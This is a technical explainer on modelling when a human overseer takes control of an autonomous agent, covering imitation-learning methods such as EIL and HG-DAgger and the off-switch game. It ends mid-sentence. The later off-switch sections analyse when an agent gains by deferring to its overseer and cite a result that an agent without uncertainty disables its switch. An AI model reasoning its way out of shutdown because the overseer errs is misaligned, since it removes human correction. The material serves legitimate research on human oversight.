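# Modelling a Human Overseer's Decision to Take Control as a Thresholded Value Judgment

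## What a takeover can say about value

Many machines that act on their own have a person watching who can take the controls at any moment, such as a safety driver in a self-driving car or an operator following a robot arm through a video link. The person is there for safety, but their decision whether to take over is also evidence of how they judge the machine's behaviour. They presumably step in when the machine does something they won't put up with and leave it alone when what it does is good enough.

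A threshold model of takeover makes this reading exact. It assumes that the person attaches some value to what the machine is doing and takes over when that value drops below a certain level. Engineers can use the model to predict when somebody will step in, or to infer what the person values from a record of takeovers. Most of the research comes from robot learning and automated driving.

### The basic rule

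The *agent* in these models is the machine, which may be a car, a robot arm or a program. The *overseer* is the person who watches the agent and can take control of it. A *takeover* is the overseer's act of taking control, which many papers call an "intervention". A *non-takeover* is a moment when the overseer could have taken control but did not.

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn to act from numerical rewards. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes a state, produces an action and gets a reward. A *state* describes the agent's situation. For a car, it might include the speed, the heading and the distance to the nearest obstacle. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A good policy earns a high *return*, which *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning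 using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu et al., 2020) defines in the usual way as the sum of all future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

*Action value*, written Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a]

The later terms matter a good deal here. Steering towards a wall does no damage for the first second or two, but its action value is low because of the crash that follows. In a takeover model, Q stands for the overseer's own valuation. The claim is only that overseers behave roughly as if they had computed it.

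The overseer also has a *tolerance*, written τ, which is the lowest value they accept without stepping in. The basic rule is then:

take over if Q(s, a) < τ; leave the agent in control if Q(s, a) ≥ τ

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the same behaviour using a region of state-action pairs that the overseer regards as good enough. The overseer stays out while the agent remains in this region and takes over as soon as it leaves.

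### A cart in a corridor

Suppose a delivery cart drives itself down a corridor while an overseer watches, holding a joystick. At one spot the cart has three possible actions, and the overseer's tolerance is 4.

| Cart's action | Q(s, a) | Q(s, a) − τ | Overseer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay central | 9 | 5 | Leaves the cart alone |
| Drift near the wall | 6 | 2 | Leaves the cart alone |
| Head for the wall | 2 | −2 | Takes over |

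Suppose an engineer has the log of the cart's actions and the overseer's responses but has never seen the numbers. In one run, the cart headed for the wall and the overseer took over, so the value of heading for the wall is below τ. This gives only an upper bound, since a value of −50 would have produced the same log entry. In another run, the cart drifted near the wall and the overseer did nothing, so the value of drifting is at least τ. Together, the two entries show that the overseer prefers drifting to heading for the wall, even though nobody asked the overseer to compare them.

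The log cannot show that the overseer prefers the central path to drifting, because the overseer does not intervene in either case. An engineer can infer from the lack of intervention only that the overseer found the behaviour good enough, not that the overseer would have done the same. The preference for the central path shows only in how the overseer uses the joystick after taking over, which is a different kind of evidence.

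A single takeover is also usually worth more than a single silence. Say the engineer knows that τ is 4 and considers every whole number from 0 to 10 equally likely as the value of an action. A takeover eliminates seven of the eleven candidates and leaves 0 to 3. A non-takeover eliminates four. On the other hand silences are plentiful, and they cover far more states and actions than takeovers do. (Ten silences for the same action in the same state are no better than one, at least while the overseer follows the rule without error.)

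### Copying the correction

When an overseer takes control, their steering already shows the agent what to do. For years, researchers who trained robots this way mostly did not model the decision to take over.

The work started from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert's actions. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to recordings of the expert. Small errors carry the agent into states that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger ones. In DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the expert supplies the right action for states the agent reaches by itself. This works well in theory, but people have to steer a vehicle that may not be responding to them, which they do badly.

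In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), where HG stands for "human-gated", the human expert decides when to take control. The agent drives until the expert sees it leave the "permitted set", the states this expert considers safe. The expert then takes over, brings the car back into the set and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries enter the training data. In tests on a real car driving among simulated parked vehicles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and one road departure, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that this was too little driving to prove much statistically.

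The permitted set is already a kind of threshold, on states rather than actions. Yet the policy learned nothing from the moments at which the expert took over. HG-DAgger used those moments only to set a cut-off for the agent's uncertainty, which it measured by the disagreement among the several neural networks that made up the agent. The algorithm logged this uncertainty at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the log to get the cut-off. (Kelly and colleagues also call this cut-off τ, but it has nothing to do with the overseer's tolerance.) In simulation, cars that started in states below the cut-off collided about twelve times less often per metre than cars that started above it, so the timing of the takeovers carried useful information even though HG-DAgger hardly used it.

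HG-DAgger also discarded everything the agent did before the expert stepped in. Mandlekar and colleagues note that retraining without those samples can change the agent's behaviour a great deal and introduce new mistakes. Spencer and colleagues ran HG-DAgger on a one-tenth-scale car learning a right turn, using only the 223 of 560 samples in which the human was in control. The car learned to avoid collisions, but it weaved, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217 against 0.0114 for the human driver. One would expect this from a training set made up largely of abrupt recoveries.

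A small counterexample by Spencer and colleagues shows a deeper problem. Turning left at one junction leads to a second, which the expert considers unacceptable, so the expert always takes over there and turns left. An agent can copy that second turn without error and still keep turning left at the first junction. It has learned to recover from the bad situation, but nothing in its training data counts against entering it. The equivalent in the corridor is a cart that steers away from walls well but keeps heading for them.

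### Using the timing and the silence

A model of the takeover decision recovers some of the information that copying discards. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) illustrates this with a household robot that loads a dishwasher while its owner watches and occasionally steps in. The owner's choice not to step in means that the robot's actions were already good enough, but a method that trains only on corrections loses this information.

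*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalises the idea by treating much human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has stated the options. A person beside a robot with an off button can press it or do nothing. To infer the person's values, one translates each option into robot behaviour. Pressing the button means that the robot does what it has done so far and then stands still, while doing nothing means that it carries on with its plan. A press therefore shows that the person prefers stopping the robot to letting it continue, and leaving the button alone shows the reverse. Tolerance can naturally be interpreted here as the value of stopping the agent.

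The timing of real takeovers carries some usable information about a person's goal, but the benefit is modest. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to fit coloured shapes into holes and could grab the arm at any time. Wang and colleagues tried to infer where a participant wanted the shape to go from the moment of the correction, the position and direction of the first push, or all of these together. Combining timing with the push worked better than using either alone, but only when they excluded corrections in the last tenth of the robot's motion. When they included those, adding timing made the inference worse than using the push alone. Timing also added nothing once a correction was over, because people tended to let go of the arm almost exactly at the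 goal. These results concern timing in general rather than a threshold rule, because Wang and colleagues predicted the moment of correction with a neural network.

Cost is another motive. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys some 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that human judgment is the closest to the intended task but expensive to collect. Later methods that follow HG-DAgger still depend on human judgment. HIL-SERL, for example, feeds human takeovers into reinforcement learning and reaches near-perfect success on precise manipulation tasks within a few hours. When a person has to watch anyway, recording only the minutes in which they touch the controls seems wasteful.

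The same rule appears in work on whether an advanced AI system would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. A rational human lets the action go ahead if its utility is at least zero and otherwise switches the robot off, which is the basic rule with a tolerance of zero. The third column of the cart table converts one scale into the other.

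The numbers from that column also show why the robot would wait. Suppose it thinks its proposed action is equally likely to be worth 5, 2 or −2 to the human. If it acts without asking, the average result is 5/3, or about 1.67. If it asks, the human blocks the bad case, so the possible results become 5, 2 and 0, and the average rises to 7/3, or about 2.33. The robot does better by leaving the off switch enabled because the human's decision reveals whether the utility is positive or negative. This argument requires a human who decides well; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer its off switch to a toddler travelling alone.

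### What has to be true of the overseer

The basic rule assumes, among other things, that the overseer is always watching. If the cart heads for the wall while the overseer is reading a message, the log will record no takeover, and the engineer will conclude that heading for the wall is worth at least 4. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervising by takeover still requires alertness, though it is less work than labelling every state.

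The rule also assumes that the overseer judges value correctly. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) built an early threshold model without this assumption. Their supervisor takes over when the safety value of the robot's state falls to a set level, but calculates that value from their own, possibly mistaken, idea of how the robot moves. The supervisor can therefore take over when the robot doesn't need it. For example, an overseer who thinks the cart turns sluggishly might value drifting near the wall at 3 instead of 6, and take over. The takeover then reflects a belief about steering, which an engineer who trusts the rule will mistake for a dislike of drifting.

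Tolerance must also stay constant. If a near miss raises it from 4 to 7 for the rest of the afternoon, the log will contain both a takeover and a non-takeover for the same drift at the same spot, and no single threshold fits both. Spencer and colleagues told their human driver to intervene as consistently as possible, an instruction few overseers outside a laboratory receive. The exact rule also assumes there is no noise in the decision, so a single slip of the hand can contradict it.

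The rule also assumes that the overseer judges the agent's current action. But a person watching a moving robot often has to decide before the action is visible, and may care more about how the last several seconds went. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, call the focus on the current action a common assumption and report that real overseers depart from it.

Finally, the overseer must act at once. If there is any delay between judgment and takeover, the cart may already be doing something else, and the log will then pair the takeover with the wrong action. Kelly and colleagues ruled out HG-DAgger for settings where the human expert cannot spot danger and react to it quickly.

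## A fixed threshold that turns takeovers and silence into constraints

If an overseer follows the basic rule exactly, each entry in the log constrains the action's value to be either at least τ or below it. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) looks for scores that satisfy as many of these constraints as possible, and the agent then takes the action with the highest score. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented the method at a robotics conference in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), and the 2021 journal paper added a counterexample to HG-DAgger and another experiment.

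### The good-enough region

Spencer and colleagues write G for the set of state-action pairs that the overseer finds good enough. Under the basic rule, G contains every pair with Q(s, a) ≥ τ. At the cart's spot in the corridor, G includes staying central and drifting but not heading for the wall. The permitted set in HG-DAgger contained only states, so it could not allow one action in a state while ruling out another.

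The agent keeps control inside G even when the overseer would have done something else, because driving and manipulation tasks usually have several acceptable solutions and the overseer often doesn't care which one the agent finds. The agent also needs less advice from the overseer, since being good enough only requires knowing where G ends, not how to act optimally everywhere.

EIL therefore trains a policy to spend little time outside G and to copy the overseer's actions in the states where the overseer had control. A weight λ sets how much the copying counts. EIL measures time outside G only up to the takeover, because otherwise the overseer's good driving afterwards would count in the agent's favour.

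### From log entries to losses

The agent scores each action with Q_θ(s, a), where θ is the set of adjustable parameters. Spencer and colleagues use costs instead of scores, so the constraints and penalties below are written with the signs reversed.

| Log entry | Constraint | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's action with no takeover | Q_θ(s, a) ≥ τ | max(0, τ − Q_θ(s, a)) |
| Agent's action just before a takeover | Q_θ(s, a) < τ | max(0, Q_θ(s, a) − τ) |
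| Overseer's action a while in control | Q_θ(s, a) > Q_θ(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q_θ(s, a′) − Q_θ(s, a)) |

The first two losses use only the timing of takeovers, and together they make up the threshold loss. The last, the copying loss, uses what the overseer did with the controls. The total loss is the threshold loss plus λ times the copying loss.

An engineer must choose how many steps count as "just before", and the car experiments used the last 15. An engineer can also mark the overseer's first few steps as bad, because the overseer may take over in a terrible position. Such a step gets two labels, and the resulting constraints do not conflict. For example, when the cart is ten centimetres from the wall, steering hard away is the best action available, but the situation is still below tolerance.

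Autonomous-driving researchers still label data in much the same way. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a system that scores candidate paths for a car. The paper treats the six seconds before a takeover as negative examples, and ordinary autonomous driving and the human's driving after the takeover as behaviour to match.

EIL uses a hinge loss instead of counting broken constraints because a count changes in jumps, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the parameters. The hinge loss is zero while a score is on the correct side of the threshold and grows steadily as the score moves further to the wrong side. It is also convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) when the score is a weighted sum of features, which the theory below requires. EIL can also use neural networks, but then the theory's guarantee no longer holds.

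### One update on the cart

Suppose τ is 0 for the learned scores, and the cart's agent currently gives 1 to staying central, −0.5 to drifting and 1.5 to heading for the wall, so it will head for the wall. In the log for this spot, the overseer did not take over when the cart drifted in an earlier run, but did take over when it headed for the wall, and then steered it back to the centre.

With λ = 1, the losses are:

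- drifting without a takeover: max(0, 0 − (−0.5)) = 0.5
- heading for the wall before a takeover: max(0, 1.5 − 0) = 1.5
- the correction compared with drifting: max(0, −0.5 − 1) = 0
- the correction compared with heading for the wall: max(0, 1.5 − 1) = 0.5

The total is 2.5. A gradient step changes each score in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 1, every positive loss moves the scores it involves by 1.

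| Cart's action | Score before | Change | Score after | Overseer's Q − τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay central | 1 | +1 from the correction | 2 | 5 |
| Drift near the wall | −0.5 | +1 from the non-takeover | 0.5 | 2 |
| Head for the wall | 1.5 | −1 from the takeover, −1 from the correction | −0.5 | −2 |

All the losses are now zero, and the cart stays central. The numbers in this example are convenient; normally this takes many steps, and the constraints may never all hold at once. The correction raised the score for staying central, while the overseer's silence only lifted drifting's score above the threshold.

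In this example, each action has its own score. In a real robot, the score depends on features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a takeover at one wall also lowers the score for heading towards other walls.

If every action scores exactly 0, none of the published losses is positive, even though the agent has learned nothing and the takeover constraint does not hold. The usual remedy is a margin, such as requiring scores of at least 1 for acceptable actions and at most −1 for unacceptable ones. Each violation of the original constraint then has a loss of at least 1, so a low average loss means few violations.

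### Why the score is not a value

True action values at successive steps depend on one another. For an agent that acts as well as possible from the next step on,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. This property is *Bellman consistency*. For example, let γ be 1 and suppose that drifting, worth 6, always brings the cart to a spot where the best action is worth 9. The drift itself must then have cost 3.

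EIL has no rewards to link the scores in this way, so the scores of 2, 0.5 and −0.5 in the table are compatible with any scores for the next spot. Spencer and colleagues keep the letter Q because the agent still picks the action with the best score, but they allow any differentiable function that fits the constraints. An engineer can therefore use the score to choose an action or to check which side of the threshold an action is on. The size of a score means very little, because the scores would still satisfy the constraints if they were all multiplied by ten. Their scale is one of several things that takeover data don't determine.

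If the score does not add up future rewards, the agent needs another way to look ahead. In the car experiments, the actions provided it. Each "action" was a path covering the next 15 steps, or about three metres, and the features were averages over the predicted states along that path. A path that ended in a wall therefore scored badly before the car set off.

The engineer can set τ to 0 for a similar reason. Adding 4 to every score and to the threshold leaves every inequality unchanged. As long as the score includes a constant term, or bias, learning can shift all the scores to suit whatever threshold the engineer picks. Spencer and colleagues write in their conference paper that the threshold "absorbs into the bias". The overseer's real tolerance still matters, because it determines when takeovers happen and hence which actions fall on each side of the threshold.

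### The no-regret theorem

In each round of EIL, the agent drives, the overseer takes over where necessary, and the algorithm sorts the new data into the categories above, adds them to all the earlier data and refits the parameters. Each new policy visits different states from the last one, so a policy that fits the old data well might do badly once it is in control.

The same difficulty arose for DAgger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts with an agent that makes a mistake with probability ε in the states an expert visits. Because errors compound, the agent can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps under its own control. For 70 steps and a 1% error rate, that is up to 49 mistakes. If the agent also had a 1% error rate in the states it reaches itself, the expected number would be 0.7.

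The solution is to treat training as a repeated game. In round i, the agent's current parameters θᵢ determine which states it visits, and these states determine a loss function ℓᵢ. Only then does the agent choose its next parameters. Its *regret* after N rounds is the average loss it actually had, minus the average loss of the best single set of parameters chosen with hindsight:

regret = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θᵢ) − ε_N, where ε_N = min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

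An algorithm is "no-regret" if this difference goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. EIL uses Follow-the-Leader, which in each round picks the parameters that would have done best on all the rounds so far. In practice, this means refitting on the accumulated data.

The theorem states that at least one of the policies produced along the way has a loss of at most ε_N + regret, measured in the states that this policy itself visits. This holds because the lowest loss in the sequence cannot exceed the average loss, which is ε_N plus the regret by definition. Suppose four rounds give losses of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 1.0, and the best fixed parameters would have averaged 0.7. Then ε_N is 0.7, the regret is 0.3 and the bound is 1.0, and the last two rounds fall below it.

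Follow-the-Leader's regret shrinks roughly as 1/N if the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at least as fast as some parabola. Hinge losses consist of straight pieces, so they need an extra term to meet this condition, normally a small quadratic penalty on the weights. The margin is then essential, because without it the penalty would pull every score to 0. More importantly, the guarantee is relative to ε_N, so it is very weak if no setting of the parameters fits the overseer's takeovers, even though the theorem still holds.

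### Stop signals alone, corrections alone

Because the total loss is a sum, Spencer and colleagues can apply the theorem to its parts. A corollary for the threshold loss alone shows that an overseer who can only press an emergency stop, without giving demonstrations, still provides enough information for the agent to learn to stay in the good-enough region, as far as the agent's parameters allow.

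However, an agent that stays in the region may still fail to do its job. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) point out that methods of this kind depend on an unstated assumption that takeovers are informative enough to single out the desired behaviour. (Srinivasa also co-wrote both EIL papers.) In their example, an overseer stops a simulated lunar lander when it descends too fast near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to avoid the ground.

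Another corollary covers training on the copying loss alone, which is in effect HG-DAgger. The agent becomes close to optimal at imitating recoveries but may be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. The two-junction counterexample illustrates this, since a left turn at the first junction always ends in a takeover at the second. Spencer and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to each bad state or miscopied action.

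| Policy at first junction | Policy at second junction | Threshold loss | Copying loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

An algorithm that uses only the last column will stay at left-left, because that policy's copying loss is already perfect, and the expert will keep taking over in every run. The threshold loss distinguishes left-left from the policies that turn right at the first junction. One of these policies has learned the wrong turn for the second junction, but this doesn't matter because it never gets there. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes the same criticism of HG-DAgger and mentions a simpler remedy, the method of Mandlekar and colleagues, which keeps all the data instead of only the human's.

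### Simulated overseers

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car and on a simulation of it. At each moment the car chose among 64 short paths and took the first step of the one with the best score. The score was a weighted sum of a constant and four features: whether the path crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how close it came to obstacles, and how far it strayed from a rough reference route. So the agent had only five weights to learn, which helps explain why about a minute of human control could be enough.

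In simulation, the overseer was a program with hand-tuned weights for the same features. It took over when the score of the car's action crossed a fixed threshold and gave back control when the score crossed back. This overseer matches the EIL model exactly, so the simulation shows how well the algorithm learns when its assumptions are true, but not whether people behave this way.

The car practised a straight hallway and a sharp corner separately. Every method started with the same very bad weights and one complete example run. Spencer and colleagues measured progress by comparing the agent's actions with the overseer's on a fixed set of states, using the overseer's own scores. EIL did better than behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger in both places, whether they counted all samples or only those in which the overseer supplied an action. HG-DAgger did about as well as DAgger for the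 same total number of samples, with less work for the overseer. Since HG-DAgger is EIL without the threshold loss, the gap between them is good evidence that the agent learned something from the timing of takeovers. The hallway was surprisingly harder than the corner, because most of its states look alike and it took longer to come across the few that matter.

An experimenter can also set a simulated overseer's tolerance. Spencer and colleagues tried five tolerances and looked at the agent after 200 steps of driving. Converted to values, the tolerances ranged from 1 for the strictest overseer to −1 for the most lax.

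A strict overseer took over so often that the agent made few mistakes and saw little variety, so learning required more of the expert's time. At the strictest extreme, the good-enough region disappears, the overseer drives all the time, and the method becomes behavioural cloning. A very lax overseer rarely took over, and the agent failed to learn because it got neither corrections nor demonstrations. An overseer between these extremes produced the best results. Spencer and colleagues conclude that a patient overseer should intervene less, but this rests on one simulated task, and a person cannot adjust their tolerance nearly as finely as a program can.

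### A human overseer and a real car

A human supervised the real car as it made a right turn. The sample counts below show how many samples each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. Jerkiness (the total change in steering angle) and distance from obstacles describe the policies after 24 rounds of 70 steps.

| Driver | Jerkiness | Mean distance from obstacles (m) | Overseer's samples | All samples |
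|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0114 | 0.675 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| HG-DAgger | 0.0217 | 0.437 | 223 | 560 |
| EIL | 0.0135 | 0.396 | 311 | 1,120 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.0090 | 0.341 | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 |

On the real car, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with 88 fewer samples from the overseer than EIL and half as many samples in total. But it drove worse, weaving from side to side with about 60% more jerkiness than EIL, whose steering was nearly as smooth as the human's. Smooth steering alone doesn't show that a policy drives well, since behavioural cloning had the smoothest steering of all but never learned to avoid collisions.

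Spencer and colleagues' own table does not support their claim that the real-car test confirmed their first finding from simulation, that EIL needs the fewest samples. They conclude in the conference paper that learning only from recoveries can harm performance, but in the journal paper that using implicit feedback (the timing of takeovers) gives a clear boost over the baseline. The conference paper's wording fits the numbers better. HG-DAgger also kept slightly further from obstacles than EIL did, and the comparison involves only one turn and one carefully instructed driver.

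Still, the threshold loss plausibly kept EIL from weaving as much. Besides the recoveries, EIL could learn from the long smooth stretches where the overseer did not intervene, and from the swerves towards a wall that led to takeovers.

### Overseers who break the rules

The journal paper's additional experiment used *CarRacing*, a simple driving game that the agent sees as pixels. The overseer was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It decided when to take over and then drove, choosing among three steering angles. The agent received the outputs of this network's hidden layer as features and had to learn only the final layer.

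EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving, because the overseer often gave very different scores to nearly identical situations. Some bad states were therefore labelled good, and some good states bad. With these contradictory labels, no single setting of the weights was best, and the agent's final weights depended heavily on its initial ones. In the theorem's terms, ε_N was high. Poor features seem unlikely to be the cause, since the agent had the overseer's own features. Spencer and colleagues think a novice human would have a similar effect, but they did not test one.

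Slow overseers can do more damage than this. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, compared EIL with HG-DAgger using data from overseers who often reacted late. On a simulated highway, cars trained with EIL crashed or left the road in every run, after travelling 129.7 units on average. Cars trained with HG-DAgger averaged 509.5 units and failed in 85% of runs. The two methods performed about equally at a roundabout and an intersection, but EIL was clearly worse at controlling a simulated humanoid, where a program replaced the human overseer. Zhu and colleagues attribute EIL's poorer results to its treating silence as approval. When the overseer is late, some of the silent steps are mistakes the overseer has not reacted to yet, and EIL rates them as better than they are.

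Korkmaz and Bıyık object more generally that no method using non-takeovers as constraints or as weights on training data models why the overseer stays silent. In EIL, a non-takeover imposes the same constraint whether the overseer was delighted with the cart or nearly grabbed the joystick.

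## Adding error to the overseer's decision

Suppose the cart drifts near the wall fifty times at the same spot, and the overseer takes over six times. Under the fixed rule, no value of drifting fits both the six takeovers and the 44 times the overseer didn't intervene. Even one accidental takeover would cause the same contradiction. EIL can tolerate such contradictions, but it doesn't explain why they happen or how many to expect.

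The alternative is a *takeover rule* that gives the probability of a takeover instead of a yes or no. Any log is then possible under any set of values, and an engineer can look for the values that make the actual log most likely.

### Flat error

In the simplest version, the overseer takes over with one probability below the line and another above it. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, built a simulated overseer of this kind. Their rule depends on the *value gap*, which is the value of what the overseer would do minus the value of what the agent does:

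P(takeover) = p if the value gap is greater than δ; 1 − p otherwise

They suggest a p close to 1, such as 0.95. An overseer with a small δ steps in over slight faults.

At the cart's usual spot, the overseer would stay central, which is worth 9. If δ is 5, the gap is 0 for staying central, 3 for drifting and 7 for heading for the wall, so the overseer takes over with probability 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. The rule agrees with a fixed tolerance of 4 here, but not in a cluttered stretch of corridor where even the best action is worth only 3. There, an overseer with the fixed tolerance would want to take over whatever the cart did, while one who looks at the gap would leave the cart alone as long as it did nearly as well as they would, which seems more lifelike.

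The simulated overseer can also judge better than it acts, because the values in the rule come from a separate reference policy. People often can too. For example, someone may see that a robot is fumbling a peg but be unable to insert it any better. For comparison, Luo and colleagues simulated an overseer who takes over at random, and agents trained to avoid takeovers generally did worse with the random overseer.

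Luo and colleagues concede that their rule may not represent real people well, and a simple calculation supports this. If the overseer has a 5% chance of taking over needlessly at each step and the cart makes ten decisions a second, the overseer will grab the joystick needlessly every two seconds on average. The errors are also independent from step to step, so an overseer who misses a mistake will almost certainly catch it a moment later, whereas a person reading a message would miss the whole episode.

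With flat error, a single decision no longer proves which side of the fixed line an action is on, and the log still provides evidence only about the side. In the earlier example, τ is 4 and every whole number from 0 to 10 is equally likely as the value of an action. One takeover now makes it 92% likely, rather than certain, that the value is below 4. Further takeovers raise that probability, but they never help distinguish a value of 3 from a value of 0.

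### Graded error

People presumably make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones. Graded error builds this in by letting the probability of a takeover rise smoothly as the value falls, usually along a logistic curve:

P(takeover) = 1 / (1 + exp((Q(s, a) − τ) / b))

The scale b sets how far a value must be from the tolerance before the overseer becomes reliable. With b = 1 and τ = 4, the probability that the overseer takes control in response to drifting, which is worth 6, is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12.

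| Cart's action | Q(s, a) | Fixed line | Flat error | Graded error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay central | 9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| Drift near the wall | 6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| An action exactly at tolerance | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Head for the wall | 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

As b shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches a fixed threshold. When b is large, the overseer's decision is close to a coin toss. At b = 10, the probability of taking control is 0.45 for drifting and 0.55 for heading for the wall.

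Under graded error, the overseer's takeover rate indicates how good an action is. Six takeovers in fifty passes is a rate of 0.12, which implies that the value of drifting is about two units of b above the tolerance. If the cart had stayed central on all fifty passes, the engineer would expect no takeovers, or perhaps one. With enough repetitions, a graded model can therefore be used to distinguish a delighted overseer from a nervous one, whom EIL treated alike.

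The fitting procedure is nevertheless close to EIL's. An engineer normally minimises the negative logarithm of each entry's probability, which for a takeover is log(1 + exp((Q − τ)/b)). With b = 1, a takeover at a value 2 above the tolerance has a loss of 2.13, compared with 2 under EIL's hinge loss. At a value 2 below the tolerance, the losses are 0.13 and 0. The graded loss is thus a hinge with a rounded corner, and the rounding removes the need for a margin. If every score equals the tolerance, every hinge loss is zero, but the graded loss is 0.69 for each entry, so the agent still has something to learn.

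Graded error copes badly with accidents. If the overseer knocks the joystick while the cart is doing something worth 20 more than the tolerance, the model assigns that takeover a probability of about two in a billion, and the entry costs 20. One such entry can outweigh many ordinary ones and drag the learned value down. With flat error, it would cost only 3. An engineer can combine the two by adding a small constant chance of a slip, for example by letting the probability run from 0.01 to 0.99 instead of from 0 to 1. (A close relative of the logistic model, the probit model, uses the cumulative normal curve.)

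### Stopping as a noisy choice

The logistic curve also follows from a more general account of choice. In the reward-rational framework of Jeon and colleagues, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(r/b), where r is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option leads to. Better options are therefore more likely but never certain. For an overseer who can only stop the agent or let it continue, this gives

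P(stop) = exp(r_stop/b) / (exp(r_stop/b) + exp(r_continue/b)) = 1 / (1 + exp((r_continue − r_stop)/b))

This is the graded rule with the value of stopping as the tolerance. Rewards here are assigned to whole stretches of behaviour, but Jeon and colleagues note that one can use action values instead.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from the weak assumption that the reward from people's choices is, on average, within some distance of the best available. Many patterns of choice satisfy this assumption. The exponential one has the highest entropy, which means it requires the fewest further assumptions. A less accurate chooser has a larger b.

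If tolerance is the value of stopping, it must vary with the situation. Stopping a cart does no harm in an empty corridor but might do a great deal on a level crossing, so a sensible overseer tolerates worse driving on the crossing. Tolerance also depends on what else the overseer can do. When the overseer can steer, the value of the alternative to letting the agent continue is the value of the overseer's own driving minus the inconvenience of taking over. This gives the value-gap rule, with δ as that inconvenience, though Luo and colleagues describe δ as the overseer's confidence level.

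An engineer can easily get the overseer's options wrong, since nobody observes them directly. If an overseer presses the off button when they could have nudged the robot's arm or spoken to it, they have also rejected those alternatives, and a model with only two options leaves that out.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is a one-shot version of the same choice with a tolerance of zero. Let U be the value of the proposed action to the overseer, and let switching off be worth 0. The agent doesn't know U, but it has a probability for each possible value. Its average can be split into two parts:

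E[U] = G − L

G is the contribution of the good outcomes and L is the size of the contribution of the bad ones. In the earlier example, where U was equally likely to be 5, 2 or −2, G is (5 + 2)/3 = 2.33 and L is 2/3 = 0.67.

For the agent, acting at once is worth G − L, and switching itself off is worth 0. A rational overseer blocks every bad outcome and allows every good one, so waiting for the overseer is worth G. This is L more than acting and G more than switching off, so the agent's gain over its next best option is the smaller of L and G. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly, however confident it is that the action is good.

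Waiting helps only because the overseer's decision depends on U. If a random event switched the agent off half the time, waiting would be worth E[U]/2, which is never better than the better of acting and switching off. The agent must also be uncertain about U. If it already knows U, the overseer can tell it nothing new, and any chance of a mistake makes waiting worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms this in a different formal setting, where an agent without uncertainty will disable the switch when the human is imperfectly rational.

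Suppose now that the overseer makes the wrong decision with a flat probability ε. Waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, because the overseer blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through. For an agent that would otherwise act, the gain becomes

(1 − ε)L − εG

which is positive only if ε is less than L/(G + L). In the example, the limit is 2/9, or about 22%. An overseer who errs more often than that is not worth asking.

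Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use graded error instead, with the logistic curve above and a tolerance of zero. In the same example, acting at once is worth 1.67, and the gain from waiting shrinks as b grows:

| Overseer's error scale b | Value of waiting | Gain over acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rational) | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.62 | −0.05 |

With b = 1, the overseer misjudges the actions worth 2 and −2 about 12% of the time, yet the agent keeps three-quarters of the gain. If the overseer misjudged every action 12% of the time, the agent would keep a gain of only 0.31, because the overseer would block the action worth 5 just as often as the action worth 2.

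If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that

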